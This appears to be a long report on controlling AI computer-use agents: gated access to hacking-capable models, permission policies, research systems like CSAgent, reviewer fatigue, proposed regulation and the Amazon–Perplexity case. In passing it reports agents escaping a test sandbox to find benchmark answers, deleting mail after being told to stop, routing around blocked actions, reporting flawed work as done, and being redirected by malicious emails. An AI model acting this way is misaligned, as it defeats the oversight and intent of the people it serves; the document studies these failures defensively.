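On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The restriction lasted about three weeks, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. The government first let trusted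 US organisations use Mythos again, then lifted most of the remaining limits after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered officials more early access.

A supplier that collects no identity records can obey an order to exclude certain customers only by also restricting customers the order doesn't cover. But collecting those records means asking millions of ordinary customers for passports in case a government later wants to exclude some of them.

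### Open weights

All of these controls depend on the supplier running the model. Once the supplier publishes the weights, it can no longer check identities, close accounts or read requests. Publishing them also violates Shevlane's condition, because users can then modify the model as they like.

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, took the unusual precaution of removing material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it published on 4 November 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%.

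The cut doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model was still very capable of attacks. It solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 33.3% for Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so anyone who wanted the missing skill could download that model instead. Someone with enough computing power might also train the skill back into K3.1 Pro. Cutting the skill from one model therefore does little unless the developers of other strong open models do the same.

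Independent tests also suggest that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains dangerous if misused. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI found that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated computer networks and that neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June to only a small group of vetted partners. Restricting access therefore kept that level of skill from the general public for about five months, which fits AISI's July estimate that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking.

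The safeguards that come with open models have been weak. When AISI and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3, it helped with exploits and attacks without objecting, according to The Decoder. The licence doesn't make up for the weak safeguards. It allows people to modify and distribute the model, and its main conditions concern large commercial services, according to TechInformed. Constantin reports that K3 escaped from a test sandbox in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. The supplier of a closed model could withdraw it after such an incident, but people who have downloaded K3 can keep using it.

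The lag is shorter for general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a broad index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached those scores earlier with private models, so open models could be further behind what suppliers have internally.

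Open models trail closed models by more on longer and harder computer-use tasks. Kimi K3 scored 84.8% on OSWorld-Verified, within a point of the best closed model in the same comparison, but that benchmark no longer distinguishes between good agents. On the harder OSWorld-Pro, the best open model tested was about 20 points behind Claude Opus 5. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests long workflows, MiniMax M3 finished less than a quarter as many as Claude Opus 4.8. These results don't cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the gap may now be smaller.

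An open-weight agent can probably already do most of the short, repetitive tasks that fraud involves, so access checks on ordinary computer use by AI would not stop a criminal willing to set up such an agent. Setup takes some effort, since Kimi K3, for example, occupies 1.4 terabytes and few people own hardware that can run it. Many would have to rent machines, and the rental companies could apply their own checks.

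### What a screening check achieves

When malicious applicants are rare, even a fairly accurate check refuses many more honest people than malicious ones. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100,000 people apply for access and 100 of them (0.1%) are malicious. A check that stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of the rest would refuse 90 malicious people and 1,998 honest ones.

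| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| Approved | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only about 4.3% of the applicants the supplier refuses are malicious, or one for every 22 honest applicants. If a wrongful refusal costs an honest applicant $500 in lost time and work, the check is still worthwhile as long as each malicious user it stops would have done more than about $11,100 of damage. A successful break-in can easily cost more than that, but a false expense claim rarely does.

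The share of malicious applicants matters as much as the accuracy of the check. If 1% of applicants were malicious instead of 0.1%, the supplier would refuse only about two honest people for each malicious one. If it applied the same check to 10 million ordinary users of a computer-use agent, it would turn away about 200,000 honest people. This is a good reason to restrict access to a narrow, dangerous skill and leave everyday computer use open.

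A second review of refused applicants would help a great deal. If it cleared 80% of the honest ones and mistakenly cleared 10% of the malicious ones, about 400 honest applicants would remain shut out and the supplier would still stop 81 of the 100 criminals. Simply letting people reapply is riskier. Anthropic allows a new application after seven days. A criminal who used a new false identity each time, with an independent 10% chance of passing, would have a 52% chance of getting in within seven attempts, or about two months. A supplier that recognises repeated faces or documents can greatly reduce that chance.

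The example also assumes that a refused criminal gives up. If 60 of the 90 could do the same damage with an open-weight model, the check would prevent harm by only 30 people and would wrongly refuse about 67 applicants for each of them. The ten malicious applicants who passed would have a more permissive model than the public does, so the supplier has to keep monitoring the people it approves.

### Protection and exclusion

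Supporters of gating can point out that Glasswing partners found thousands of serious flaws in their own code while Mythos Preview was unavailable to the general public. A five-month head start is useful if defenders use it to repair software, because the repairs will still protect them when an open model catches up. Gating can also give defenders more freedom than a single rule for everyone, because a supplier that can't tell a hospital's security team from a gang has to refuse both or help both.

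Critics object that a private company decides who may defend themselves with the best tools. The company writes the criteria, judges the applications and can end the access. Nobody outside it has to review these decisions unless a law requires a licence or an appeal. The US government takes part in Anthropic's reviews for Specialized Access, but this may reassure Americans more than a foreign electric utility whose network the model could help test.

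The rules also favour established firms. Individuals can't apply for either company's tiers for offensive testing, so an independent tester has to join or found a business. A new firm may lack the full year of registration or the client references that Anthropic asks for, and may struggle to get those references without the tools its competitors have. Customers have to let the supplier keep sensitive records of their security work, unless they qualify for an exemption.

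Competition makes this worse, because Anthropic sells its own security product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2. An outside company can apply to use the model in a managed service, or in a defensive product whose customers can't give the model instructions, but Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers instruct it. Anthropic can't vet those customers, which is a real safety reason for the rule. But the rule also protects Claude Security from rivals, and an outsider can't easily tell which motive matters more.

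Suppliers have reduced the exclusion somewhat. Individual researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for the lower tiers, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced grants for patching widely used projects, starting with a small number of pilots. These measures help defensive work much more than offensive testing.

The case for gating a skill is strong when it can do great damage, few honest people need it, and open models don't yet have it. Hacking at the level of the newest closed models still meets these conditions, though each open release narrows the gap. Ordinary computer use doesn't, because millions of people have an honest use for it and open models can already do much of it. A supplier that gates a skill could address much of the criticism by giving reasons for each refusal, having someone outside the original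 review hear appeals, and setting a date to reconsider the restriction once a comparable open model appears.

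## Setting what the system may do on a machine and when it must ask

Suppliers sell ordinary computer use to almost anyone, so the deployer has to decide what an agent may do with a particular mailbox or expenses system.

### Why an agent has all of its user's rights

When an employee signs in to webmail, the site gives the browser a session cookie, a short piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request. The site treats any request with that cookie as the employee's own, whether a person or an agent made it. Similarly, a program that the employee starts can normally open any file the employee can. An agent working in the employee's browser can therefore read years of mail, send messages in the employee's name and empty the mailbox, even though the expense claim needs only two receipts.

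Telling the agent to be careful doesn't remove any of these rights. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. If its login had only allowed it to read mail, every deletion would have failed.

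### Preparing the machine and the accounts

Microsoft's documentation for Copilot Studio recommends first setting up a machine that only runs the agent. The deployer then creates a user account with only the permissions the task needs, installs only the necessary programs, and uses Windows settings to stop anything else from running. Finally, the deployer restricts the browser to a short list of trusted sites.

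By default, a Copilot Studio agent can operate any site or program. A deployer can switch on an allow list, but this only prevents the agent from acting on unlisted pages, not from opening them. In Microsoft's example, an agent limited to microsoft.com and the Edge browser can still open Bing from Edge's search bar. A search sends the typed words to Bing, so a misled agent could leak an account number this way even if it couldn't click anything on the results page. Microsoft also recommends a browser policy that limits which sites the machine can reach, and a deployer concerned about leaks needs both.

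Stored logins can also give an agent more access than its task requires. A password stored for *.contoso.com, for example, works on every subdomain of that site. Builders can share an agent without sharing their own access by choosing the setting that makes each user sign in with their own credentials.

Copilot Studio can also email a reviewer when it detects text that may be intended to redirect the agent. If nobody answers within a time limit, the run stops, which is the safer default. Microsoft warns that a reviewer who didn't start the run probably can't see what the agent has done, and so can't judge the request properly. A company that sends all these emails to a central security team may therefore get quick but poorly informed answers.

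Every run also needs a log, a way to stop it and a way to undo its effects. During a test run, Copilot Studio shows the agent's reasoning and actions step by step, with a live picture of the machine and a stop button. The log should record the actions that the harness carried out as well as the model's account of them, and the deployer should keep it where the agent can't edit it. A script that the model has started can keep running after the model stops, so a complete stop also ends those programs and cancels the agent's logins. Undoing a run's effects is easiest if the deployer has the agent work on drafts, keeps old versions of files and copies the whole virtual machine before the run, although these steps can't recall an email that the agent has already sent.

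### Rules that depend on the user's request

Fixed permissions are often too crude. An agent that tidies a folder has to delete files, but it shouldn't delete every file it can reach. Gong and colleagues built CSAgent, a research system from September 2025, to make permissions depend on the user's request and the state of the machine.

CSAgent's developers use a language model to write the rules before anyone uses the agent. The model labels each function of a program, such as "delete file" or "send email", as normal, conditional or dangerous. Reading the time is normal, while resetting the system is dangerous and requires special handling, such as the user's confirmation. For a conditional function, the model predicts the purposes a user might have and writes rules for each one. For example, if the purpose of deleting a file is to clear out temporary files, the file must be in a temporary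 folder and old enough. If the user wants to remove a particular file, the request must name it and the file must not be critical to the system. Removing duplicates in bulk requires a recent backup.

Rules for clicks are harder to write, because a click at given coordinates has no fixed meaning. CSAgent uses a language model to search the app's source code for the parts that respond to each button, and an analysis tool to trace what those parts do. When the agent clicks, CSAgent looks up which button is at that point and applies the rules for that button's function.

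During a run, a second model reads the user's instruction, picks the matching purposes from the prepared list and extracts details such as the recipient of a message. It works while the agent is planning its first action, which saves time. CSAgent then checks each action against current facts, including the time, the agent's earlier actions and the details of the request. If *P*(*f*, *i*) is the set of rules for function *f* under purpose *i*, then:

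*f* may run under *i* only if every rule in *P*(*f*, *i*) is true at that moment

If a rule isn't met, CSAgent either asks the user or gives the agent a hint about what went wrong. A malicious email can't easily change the result, because CSAgent takes the purpose from the user's instruction and the facts from trusted sources.

Gong and colleagues compared CSAgent with an unprotected agent and with a system that has a language model write new rules before every action. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

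| Test | How the agent acts | Unprotected | Rules written during the run | CSAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Programming interface | 47.18% | 4.82% | 1.97% |
| AgentBench | Command line | not given | 1.00% | 0.11% |
| AndroidWorld | Screen | not given | 5.09% | 1.21% |

The researchers report that CSAgent blocked 99.36% of attacks, using the geometric mean of the three rates. The ordinary average is 98.9%. Only AgentDojo includes its own attacks. For the other tests, the researchers paired requests with actions that didn't match them and counted how many CSAgent let through. After one round of corrections to the rules, CSAgent blocked all of these too, though a new set of attacks would be a better test of the corrected rules.

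CSAgent increased running time by 6.83% on average, but by 48.46% on AgentDojo. When AgentDojo's agents were under attack, they completed 53.75% of their original tasks without protection and 35.48% with CSAgent, mainly because CSAgent treats web pages and emails as untrusted and blocks actions that depend on them. In these tests, a task ended at the first block, whereas in practice a person could approve the action and let the agent continue. But an expense claim is built from emailed receipts, so CSAgent might often have to interrupt the employee for approval.

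Gong and colleagues also prove that CSAgent never carries out an unsafe action, assuming that the rules cover every danger and that any action the user has authorised is safe. The second assumption is doubtful because people often approve actions they shouldn't. The rules for clicking are also hard to produce for software an employer buys, because they come from source code, which the employer rarely has. The tests on screens covered only Android apps.

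### One rule for every route

Suppose the employer lets an agent create draft claims through the expenses system's programming interface but blocks the call that submits them. If the agent also has the website open under the employee's login, it can click "Submit" there instead, because the rule covers only calls to the interface.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to try another path after a refusal. This helps if the agent can finish the task without a sensitive file, but it does harm if the person wanted to prevent the result itself and not just one way of reaching it, as with the OpenAI agent that wrote accounts directly into a database.

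*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a five-step method that attaches each rule to an effect, such as "submit this claim". The rule applies whether the agent uses the screen, the command line, programming interfaces, scripts, or tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software.

1. The deployer lists the lasting effects an agent could have, finds where each is recorded, and works backwards to every route that leads there. All routes must pass through an enforcement point. To test this, software removes that point from a map of the routes. If any route still reaches the record, the agent has a way around the check.
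2. A converter turns each action into the same ten-part description, which includes the person responsible, the operation, the recipient, the quantity and the purpose. A click and a command that do the same thing should get the same description.
3. The system compares the description with the agent's permission and its earlier actions. If both allow it, the system notes the current state of the record and issues a single-use ticket for that action by that route.
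4. Immediately before the change, the system converts the action again and compares it with the ticket. It refuses if the permission has expired or the record has changed. If the agent has switched routes, the system cancels the ticket and the agent has to go back to step 3.
5. The system that holds the record makes the change and returns a receipt. If no receipt arrives, the outcome counts as unknown, and the agent has to find out what happened before trying again. Otherwise it might submit the same claim twice.

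The ticket applies to one route because different routes can have different default settings. For example, a form might share a document with one colleague, while the equivalent command shares it with the whole team by default. The check on earlier actions covers harmful combinations. An agent may have permission to read a confidential file and to email a client, but doing both could disclose the file.

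Zhu and Wang tested the method on 12 kinds of effect and 1,732 scenarios, with two versions of the software. Both versions gave the expected result every time. They then worked out how many scenarios simpler arrangements would have handled correctly.

| Checks in place | Scenarios handled correctly | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A guard on the screen only | 576 | 33.3% |
| One policy shared by all routes | 1,440 | 83.1% |
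| The full method | 1,732 | 100% |

The screen guard is even weaker than its 33.3% score suggests, because 480 of its 576 correct results were permitted actions that it let through. It stopped only 96 of the 1,252 cases that needed a refusal or a new check. The shared policy missed 292 cases: 96 switches of route, 96 changes to the record after approval and 100 harmful combinations.

The perfect score shows that the method is logically consistent, but not that it would protect a real office, because Zhu and Wang wrote both the rules and the scenarios and tested the software on structured actions instead of real clicks. They also haven't released their code. The guarantee covers only the routes on the deployer's list. An open command line offers too many routes to list, so they advise limiting it to defined operations or leaving it out.

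The system that holds the record has to perform the last check. An employer could add this check to its own expenses system but not to another company's webmail. Restricting the agent's account on the system that holds the record is easier and provides much of the benefit. If the account doesn't have the right to submit claims, the agent can't submit one through the screen, a script or any other route, unless it has another login.

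### Narrowing permissions during a task

An agent may start with suitable permissions and then open a malicious email or drift from its task. Microsoft announced controls for this problem on 19 October 2026 in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026), a post by its vice president for identity. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) describes how the controls work together.

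Dynamic Permissions gives an agent access for one assignment. That access ends with the assignment and never exceeds that of the employee responsible for the agent. Dynamic Agent Risk continually scores the agent's behaviour from login, device, network and cloud service data. Dynamic Conditional Access uses the score to narrow the agent's access or require a person's approval. At the highest risk levels, the company can isolate or stop the agent. In the expense example, an agent that opened a suspicious message might keep its access to the calendar but lose the right to edit the claim until the employee had looked at it.

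Removing only an agent's permission to change data is less disruptive than ending the task, but it doesn't prevent leaks. An agent that can still read private files and load outside web pages can send information out through its page requests. Limiting the agent to the employee's own access also protects little if that employee has broad access, such as a finance director.

Microsoft's tools for finding agents now cover 60 types that run on employees' own machines. They detect agents by their activity, so an agent that is installed but not yet used may not appear. Lagonsin (2026), in *Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents*, reports that other AI agents will supervise the working ones and keep a record for later review. Neither Lagonsin nor EconoTimes reports how often the risk score is wrong, the figure a buyer most needs. Nair (2026), in *MS Entra Dynamic Permissions For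 Detecting Excessive AI Agent Access*, still described Dynamic Permissions as a preview on 20 November.

### A permission policy for the expense claim

The policy below is for the employee who wants to claim a train fare and a hotel in Leeds. It assumes that the employer runs the expenses system and can create a separate account there for the agent.

| Line | Subject | Rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
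| 1 | Machine | The agent works on a new virtual machine that contains no other files | The employer's IT system creates the machine and deletes it after the claim |
| 2 | Identity | The agent uses its own logins, linked to the employee's name, and never the employee's browser | Separate accounts |
| 3 | Time | Access ends after one hour, or when the draft is ready | Expiry dates on the logins |
| 4 | Mail | It may read one folder, where the employee has put the two receipts. It may not send, forward or delete | Mailbox permissions |
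| 5 | Calendar | It may read the entry for the trip and change nothing | A shared calendar that contains only that entry |
| 6 | Programs | It may use a browser and a PDF reader, but no command line or scripts | Windows application control |
| 7 | Sites | It may load the mail, calendar and expenses sites and no others | Browser policy and a network filter |
| 8 | Uploads | It may upload the two receipts | The machine holds no other documents |
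| 9 | Claim | It may create and edit one draft of up to $500 | The agent's role in the expenses system |
| 10 | Bank details | It may not view or change them | The same role |
| 11 | Submission | It may not submit by any route. The employee reads the draft and submits it | The same role, which lacks the right to submit |
| 12 | Questions | It must ask if a receipt is missing, the amounts conflict or the site requests something unexpected | Instructions to the model |
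| 13 | Record | Every action goes into a log, with a screenshot before and after each change | The harness, which stores the log on another machine |
| 14 | Stopping | The employee can stop the run at any time, and it stops by itself after 100 actions | The harness, which also cancels the logins |

Only line 12 relies on the model's judgement, so the employer shouldn't make anything dangerous depend on it. The other lines hold even if the agent is confused or misled. A receipt could still contain hidden instructions, but the agent couldn't email anyone or load an outside site. The worst likely result is a wrong draft, which the employee can correct.

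Line 11 makes the employee's own click the confirmation step. If the expenses system can't offer a draft-only account, the harness has to block submission until the employee approves. To do that, it has to detect the "Submit" button, the Enter key and any other way of sending the form, which is much easier to get wrong than a draft-only account.

Suppose setting up the policy takes the employer ten hours of staff time, and moving the receipts in line 4 takes an employee one minute per claim. The average time saved on the 15-minute claim in the earlier example would fall from 8.4 minutes to 7.4. The employer would recover its ten hours after about 81 claims, so the policy makes sense for a company with hundreds of travelling staff but probably not for one person who travels twice a year.

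### When it pays to ask

Let *q* be the chance that the agent's next action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, *r* the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and *c* the cost of asking. Without a check, the expected loss is *qL*. With one, the deployer pays *c* and still expects to lose (1 − *r*)*qL*. Asking is therefore worthwhile when:

*q* × *r* × *L* > *c*

If an action has a 0.5% chance of error, a mistake costs $500 and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, reviewing the action saves $2 on average. That justifies a review that costs $1, or about 90 seconds of someone's time at $40 an hour. If the reviewer is tired and catches only 30% of errors, the same review saves $0.75 on average, which is less than it costs. It breaks even at a catch rate of 40%.

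The loss should include only harm the deployer can't cheaply correct. If someone can correct a draft for $20, even an alert reviewer's check is worth only eight cents. The harness should therefore ask before submission, not after every field. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action, which would help people decide how carefully to review it.

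At the other extreme, if a payment has a 0.5% chance of losing $50,000, checking it is worth up to $75 even if the reviewer catches only 30% of errors. The employer should also improve a review that misses so many errors, for example by having someone else check the payment against the original invoice.

The formula leaves out the cost of wrongly refusing a correct action. If reviewers refuse 1% of correct actions and each refusal costs $20 in delay, these refusals add about $0.20 to the cost of every check. The deployer also has to estimate *q*, which is difficult when errors are rare. At an error rate of 0.5%, finding ten mistakes would take about 2,000 carefully checked actions.

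### What happens when people approve too much

Reviewers catch a smaller share of malicious actions as the number of requests grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that asks a reviewer about five actions with one that asks about hundreds. By the three-hundredth routine request, the reviewer is likely to approve a malicious action without reading it, so the guard that asks more often gives less protection.

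An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions a day, each with a 0.5% chance of error. An error would cost $500 on 20 of them and $5 on the other 280. If the harness asks about all 300 and the reviewer catches 30% of errors, the checks cost $300 and prevent about $17 of expected losses. If it asks only about the 20 $500 actions and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, the checks cost $20 and prevent $40 of expected losses.

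In a controlled study, Yan measured how well people catch unwanted actions. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

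People who wrote rules got the weakest protection. Their rate of blocking unwanted actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who judged each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points lower than the automatic reviewer's. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. Participants in this group had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. The rules cut prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

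Those 148 actions were about 60% of the unwanted actions in that group. The 20-point difference implies that people who judged every action still let through about 40%. If people catch 60% of unwanted actions, the check in the $500 example is worth $1.50, still more than it costs. But more than a third of the actions in Yan's study were unwanted, and people may be less alert when only one action in 200 is wrong. On the other hand, some participants may have approved an extra action because they liked it, which the study would count as a failure.

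Evidence from real use suggests that many people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, when the alternative could be hundreds of prompts in one session. In 31 cases, the prompt didn't give the user enough information, because it showed the command but not what it would do to the files. The command "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine but runs whatever code that file contains.

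*Let the Agent Do It?* reports a similar decline among software practitioners, who said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. A supplier that stops asking because a user has approved many requests in a row may therefore be mistaking boredom for trust.

Even an alert reviewer may lack the information needed to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can look harmless by itself but complete a forbidden sequence of actions. If the agent has just read a confidential file, a prompt such as "Send this email?" should mention it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that users have to supervise the agent while doing their own work, and often can't keep up with it in real time.

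A deployer can measure its reviewers' catch rate by mixing a few deliberately wrong requests in with the real ones and having the harness block them even if a reviewer approves them. If reviewers caught 24 of 40, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 74%. The whole interval is above the 40% needed in the $500 example, so even this small test would justify keeping the check.

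### Asking at better moments

People can also guide an agent before it acts. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source prototype, built at Microsoft Research, for studying how people and agents work together. Before starting work, the agent asks about unclear instructions and shows its plan as a list of ordinary sentences, which the user can edit and must accept. In the expense example, the employee could notice at this point that the agent planned to claim for the wrong hotel.

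While the agent works, the user can pause it, take over the browser and hand control back. The agent asks for approval before high-stakes actions such as a booking. After the task, the user can review the agent's steps or ask the agent about them. Reviewing the steps is safer because agents often report flawed work as done.

Mozannar and colleagues tried to interrupt the user as little as possible. The lead agent asks the user for clarification or help only after the other agents have failed. This reduces fatigue, but if an agent misreads an amount without detecting the error, it does not ask for help. High-stakes actions therefore need a separate approval rule. The researchers also acknowledge that they had no clear measure of the right moment to interrupt and chose their wording by trying the system out.

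Agreeing on a plan first probably prevents misunderstandings with less effort than repeated approvals do, though Mozannar and colleagues present this benefit as a hypothesis. The plan doesn't protect against an email that later redirects the agent, unless the harness holds the agent to the plan. The prototype also lets one person run several tasks at once, and its designers recognise that people's ability to supervise them all is the main limit. An employee with ten agents gets about ten times as many requests, and is likely to catch a smaller share of the problems in each agent's requests.

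### Should the law require these controls?

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes regulating what agents show their users and what they let users do. Governments already regulate other interfaces. Several countries require marketing emails to offer an easy way to unsubscribe, and European and Californian privacy laws require that people be given certain choices about their personal data. Requiring a button can also force changes to the underlying software, since a "stop" button works only if the software can stop the agent.

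After studying 22 agent systems, the researchers identified six features that a law could require:

- a visible record of the agent's plans and actions
- ways to pause the agent or take over from it
- a "watch mode", in which the user has to supervise the agent on sensitive sites such as a bank's
- rules that users can write themselves, including when the agent must ask
- a memory that users can inspect and correct
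- a display showing that the agent is in a sandbox and whether the sandbox is still secure

Suppliers already have commercial reasons to offer some of these controls, because they make agents easier to use. Feng and colleagues still want legal requirements, so that a supplier can't remove a control for slowing people down or doing badly in a market test. They would start with features that suppliers have little reason to provide, such as the sandbox display. It might have helped in Anthropic's 2026 incidents, in which a configuration error left test machines connected to the internet. But nobody has settled how to measure a sandbox's condition, and a display that wrongly showed a sandbox as secure would be worse than having no display.

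The evidence on approvals weakens the case for some of the other features. Yan's participants wrote their own rules and got less protection. Watch mode requires the user to be present, but Feng and colleagues concede that people may stop paying attention, as drivers of partly self-driving Teslas do even with their hands on the wheel. A visible record can also mislead if the model's stated reasons aren't its real ones, and a very detailed record may be too long for anyone to read.

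If a law only required an approval button, people could get hundreds of prompts and approve them without reading. Requiring controls that work when tested would do more good. Feng and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes and independent evaluators check whether a required feature works as intended. For a stop button, an evaluator could measure how many actions the agent completes after someone presses it and whether its scripts keep running. For an approval prompt, it could measure how many planted errors ordinary users catch after a full day of using the agent.

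## Deciding which websites and apps must let it in

A stop button helps the person who sent an agent, but the owner of a website the agent visits can't press that button and may not want the visit. To refuse an agent, the owner first has to notice it. In August 2026, a US appeals court ruled on one way of keeping agents out, a month after lawmakers introduced a bill that would give some agents a right of entry.

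### How a site recognises an agent

Websites can most easily block agents that identify themselves. Many sites publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the automated visitors they don't want. Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon had added a rule against ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches live information for ChatGPT, after already excluding the crawler that collects OpenAI's training data. Compliance with the file is voluntary. A site can also refuse any request whose user-agent string contains a listed name, but this stops only agents whose suppliers identify them honestly.

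Signed identification makes the name hard to fake. The supplier creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed web address. Each request carries a signature, which the supplier's software computes from the private key and details such as the site's name and an expiry time. The site fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches. An impostor who copies the name "ChatGPT" can't produce the signature. A stolen signature soon expires and doesn't work on another site. OpenAI introduced these signatures for its ChatGPT agent in 2025.

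A valid signature identifies the supplier but not the user, and it doesn't show that the agent will behave well. Sites also learn very little from a missing signature, because browsers operated by people don't send one either. Signing is harder when the agent runs on the user's machine, because the user can copy a private key stored there. The supplier therefore has to sign each request remotely or issue a separate key to every device.

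To find agents that don't identify themselves, a site has to study behaviour. Code in the page can record how the pointer moves, how quickly text appears and how long the visitor waits between clicks. An agent may pause for several seconds while the model reads a screenshot, then click the exact centre of a button without moving the pointer across the page. Few people do that, but someone who navigates by keyboard or uses a screen reader can behave just as unusually. If agents make 2% of a million visits, and a check catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of people, it will flag 18,000 agents and 9,800 people, so more than a third of those flagged will be human. Showing flagged visitors a puzzle is less harsh than refusing them entry, but an agent's user can solve the puzzle and hand the session back to the agent.

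An agent in the user's own browser is the hardest to detect because it has the user's network address, session cookie and browser version. The user and the agent may also take turns within one visit, so a detector would have to judge each click instead of each visitor.

The last method is to forbid agents in the site's terms of service, the contract that customers accept when they open an account. The terms apply whether or not the owner notices the agent, but the owner needs evidence of a breach before closing an account or suing.

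### Comet in the Amazon store

All of these methods came up in the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser view and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page. Requests for Amazon's pages still travel from the user's computer to Amazon, as they would with any browser.

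Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's assistant. Amazon alleges, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got past it. Amazon also says it contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September and sent a cease-and-desist letter on 31 October. It sued a few days later.

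JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It's a Victim of AI Lockpicking* reports that Amazon also alleged that Comet misrepresented itself as Google Chrome. This is less damning than it sounds, because Comet uses the same open-source code as Chrome. The Brave browser uses that code too, and it also sends Chrome's string. The overnight update is harder to explain innocently, if Amazon's account of it is right.

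The companies also disagreed about Amazon's motive. In its letter, Amazon (2025) cited press coverage of security audits in which Comet read an obvious phishing email, visited the malicious site and asked the user for bank details. In a filing that Courthouse News quotes, Perplexity replied that Amazon's real concern was advertising, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it. These explanations could both be true, since a shop that sells advertising space loses money when an AI agent browses in place of a person, and an agent that falls for phishing emails endangers the shop's customers.

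### The March injunction

On 9 March 2026, the district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the case. Judge Maxine Chesney found that Perplexity had probably entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's.

That reasoning had a precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision about a company that used logins its customers had shared. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that under this decision, a platform may withdraw an outside company's permission even if users have shared their passwords, and a company that continues after a cease-and-desist letter violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking.

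The order barred Perplexity from using agents to enter Amazon's protected systems and from using any accounts to do so. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that it also required Perplexity to delete customer data the agent had collected behind the login. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the judge refused to suspend the order for the whole appeal but gave Perplexity seven days to ask the higher court. On 17 March, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the appeal judges had suspended the order, so it restrained Comet for a few days at most.

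### Why the appeals court disagreed

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out Amazon's injunction against Perplexity's AI shopping agent on 4 August 2026. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer, did so without authorisation or beyond it, obtained information from a protected computer, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, notes that Amazon had met the loss requirement. But Amazon failed on the first element, access, so the judges did not have to decide whose permission counted.

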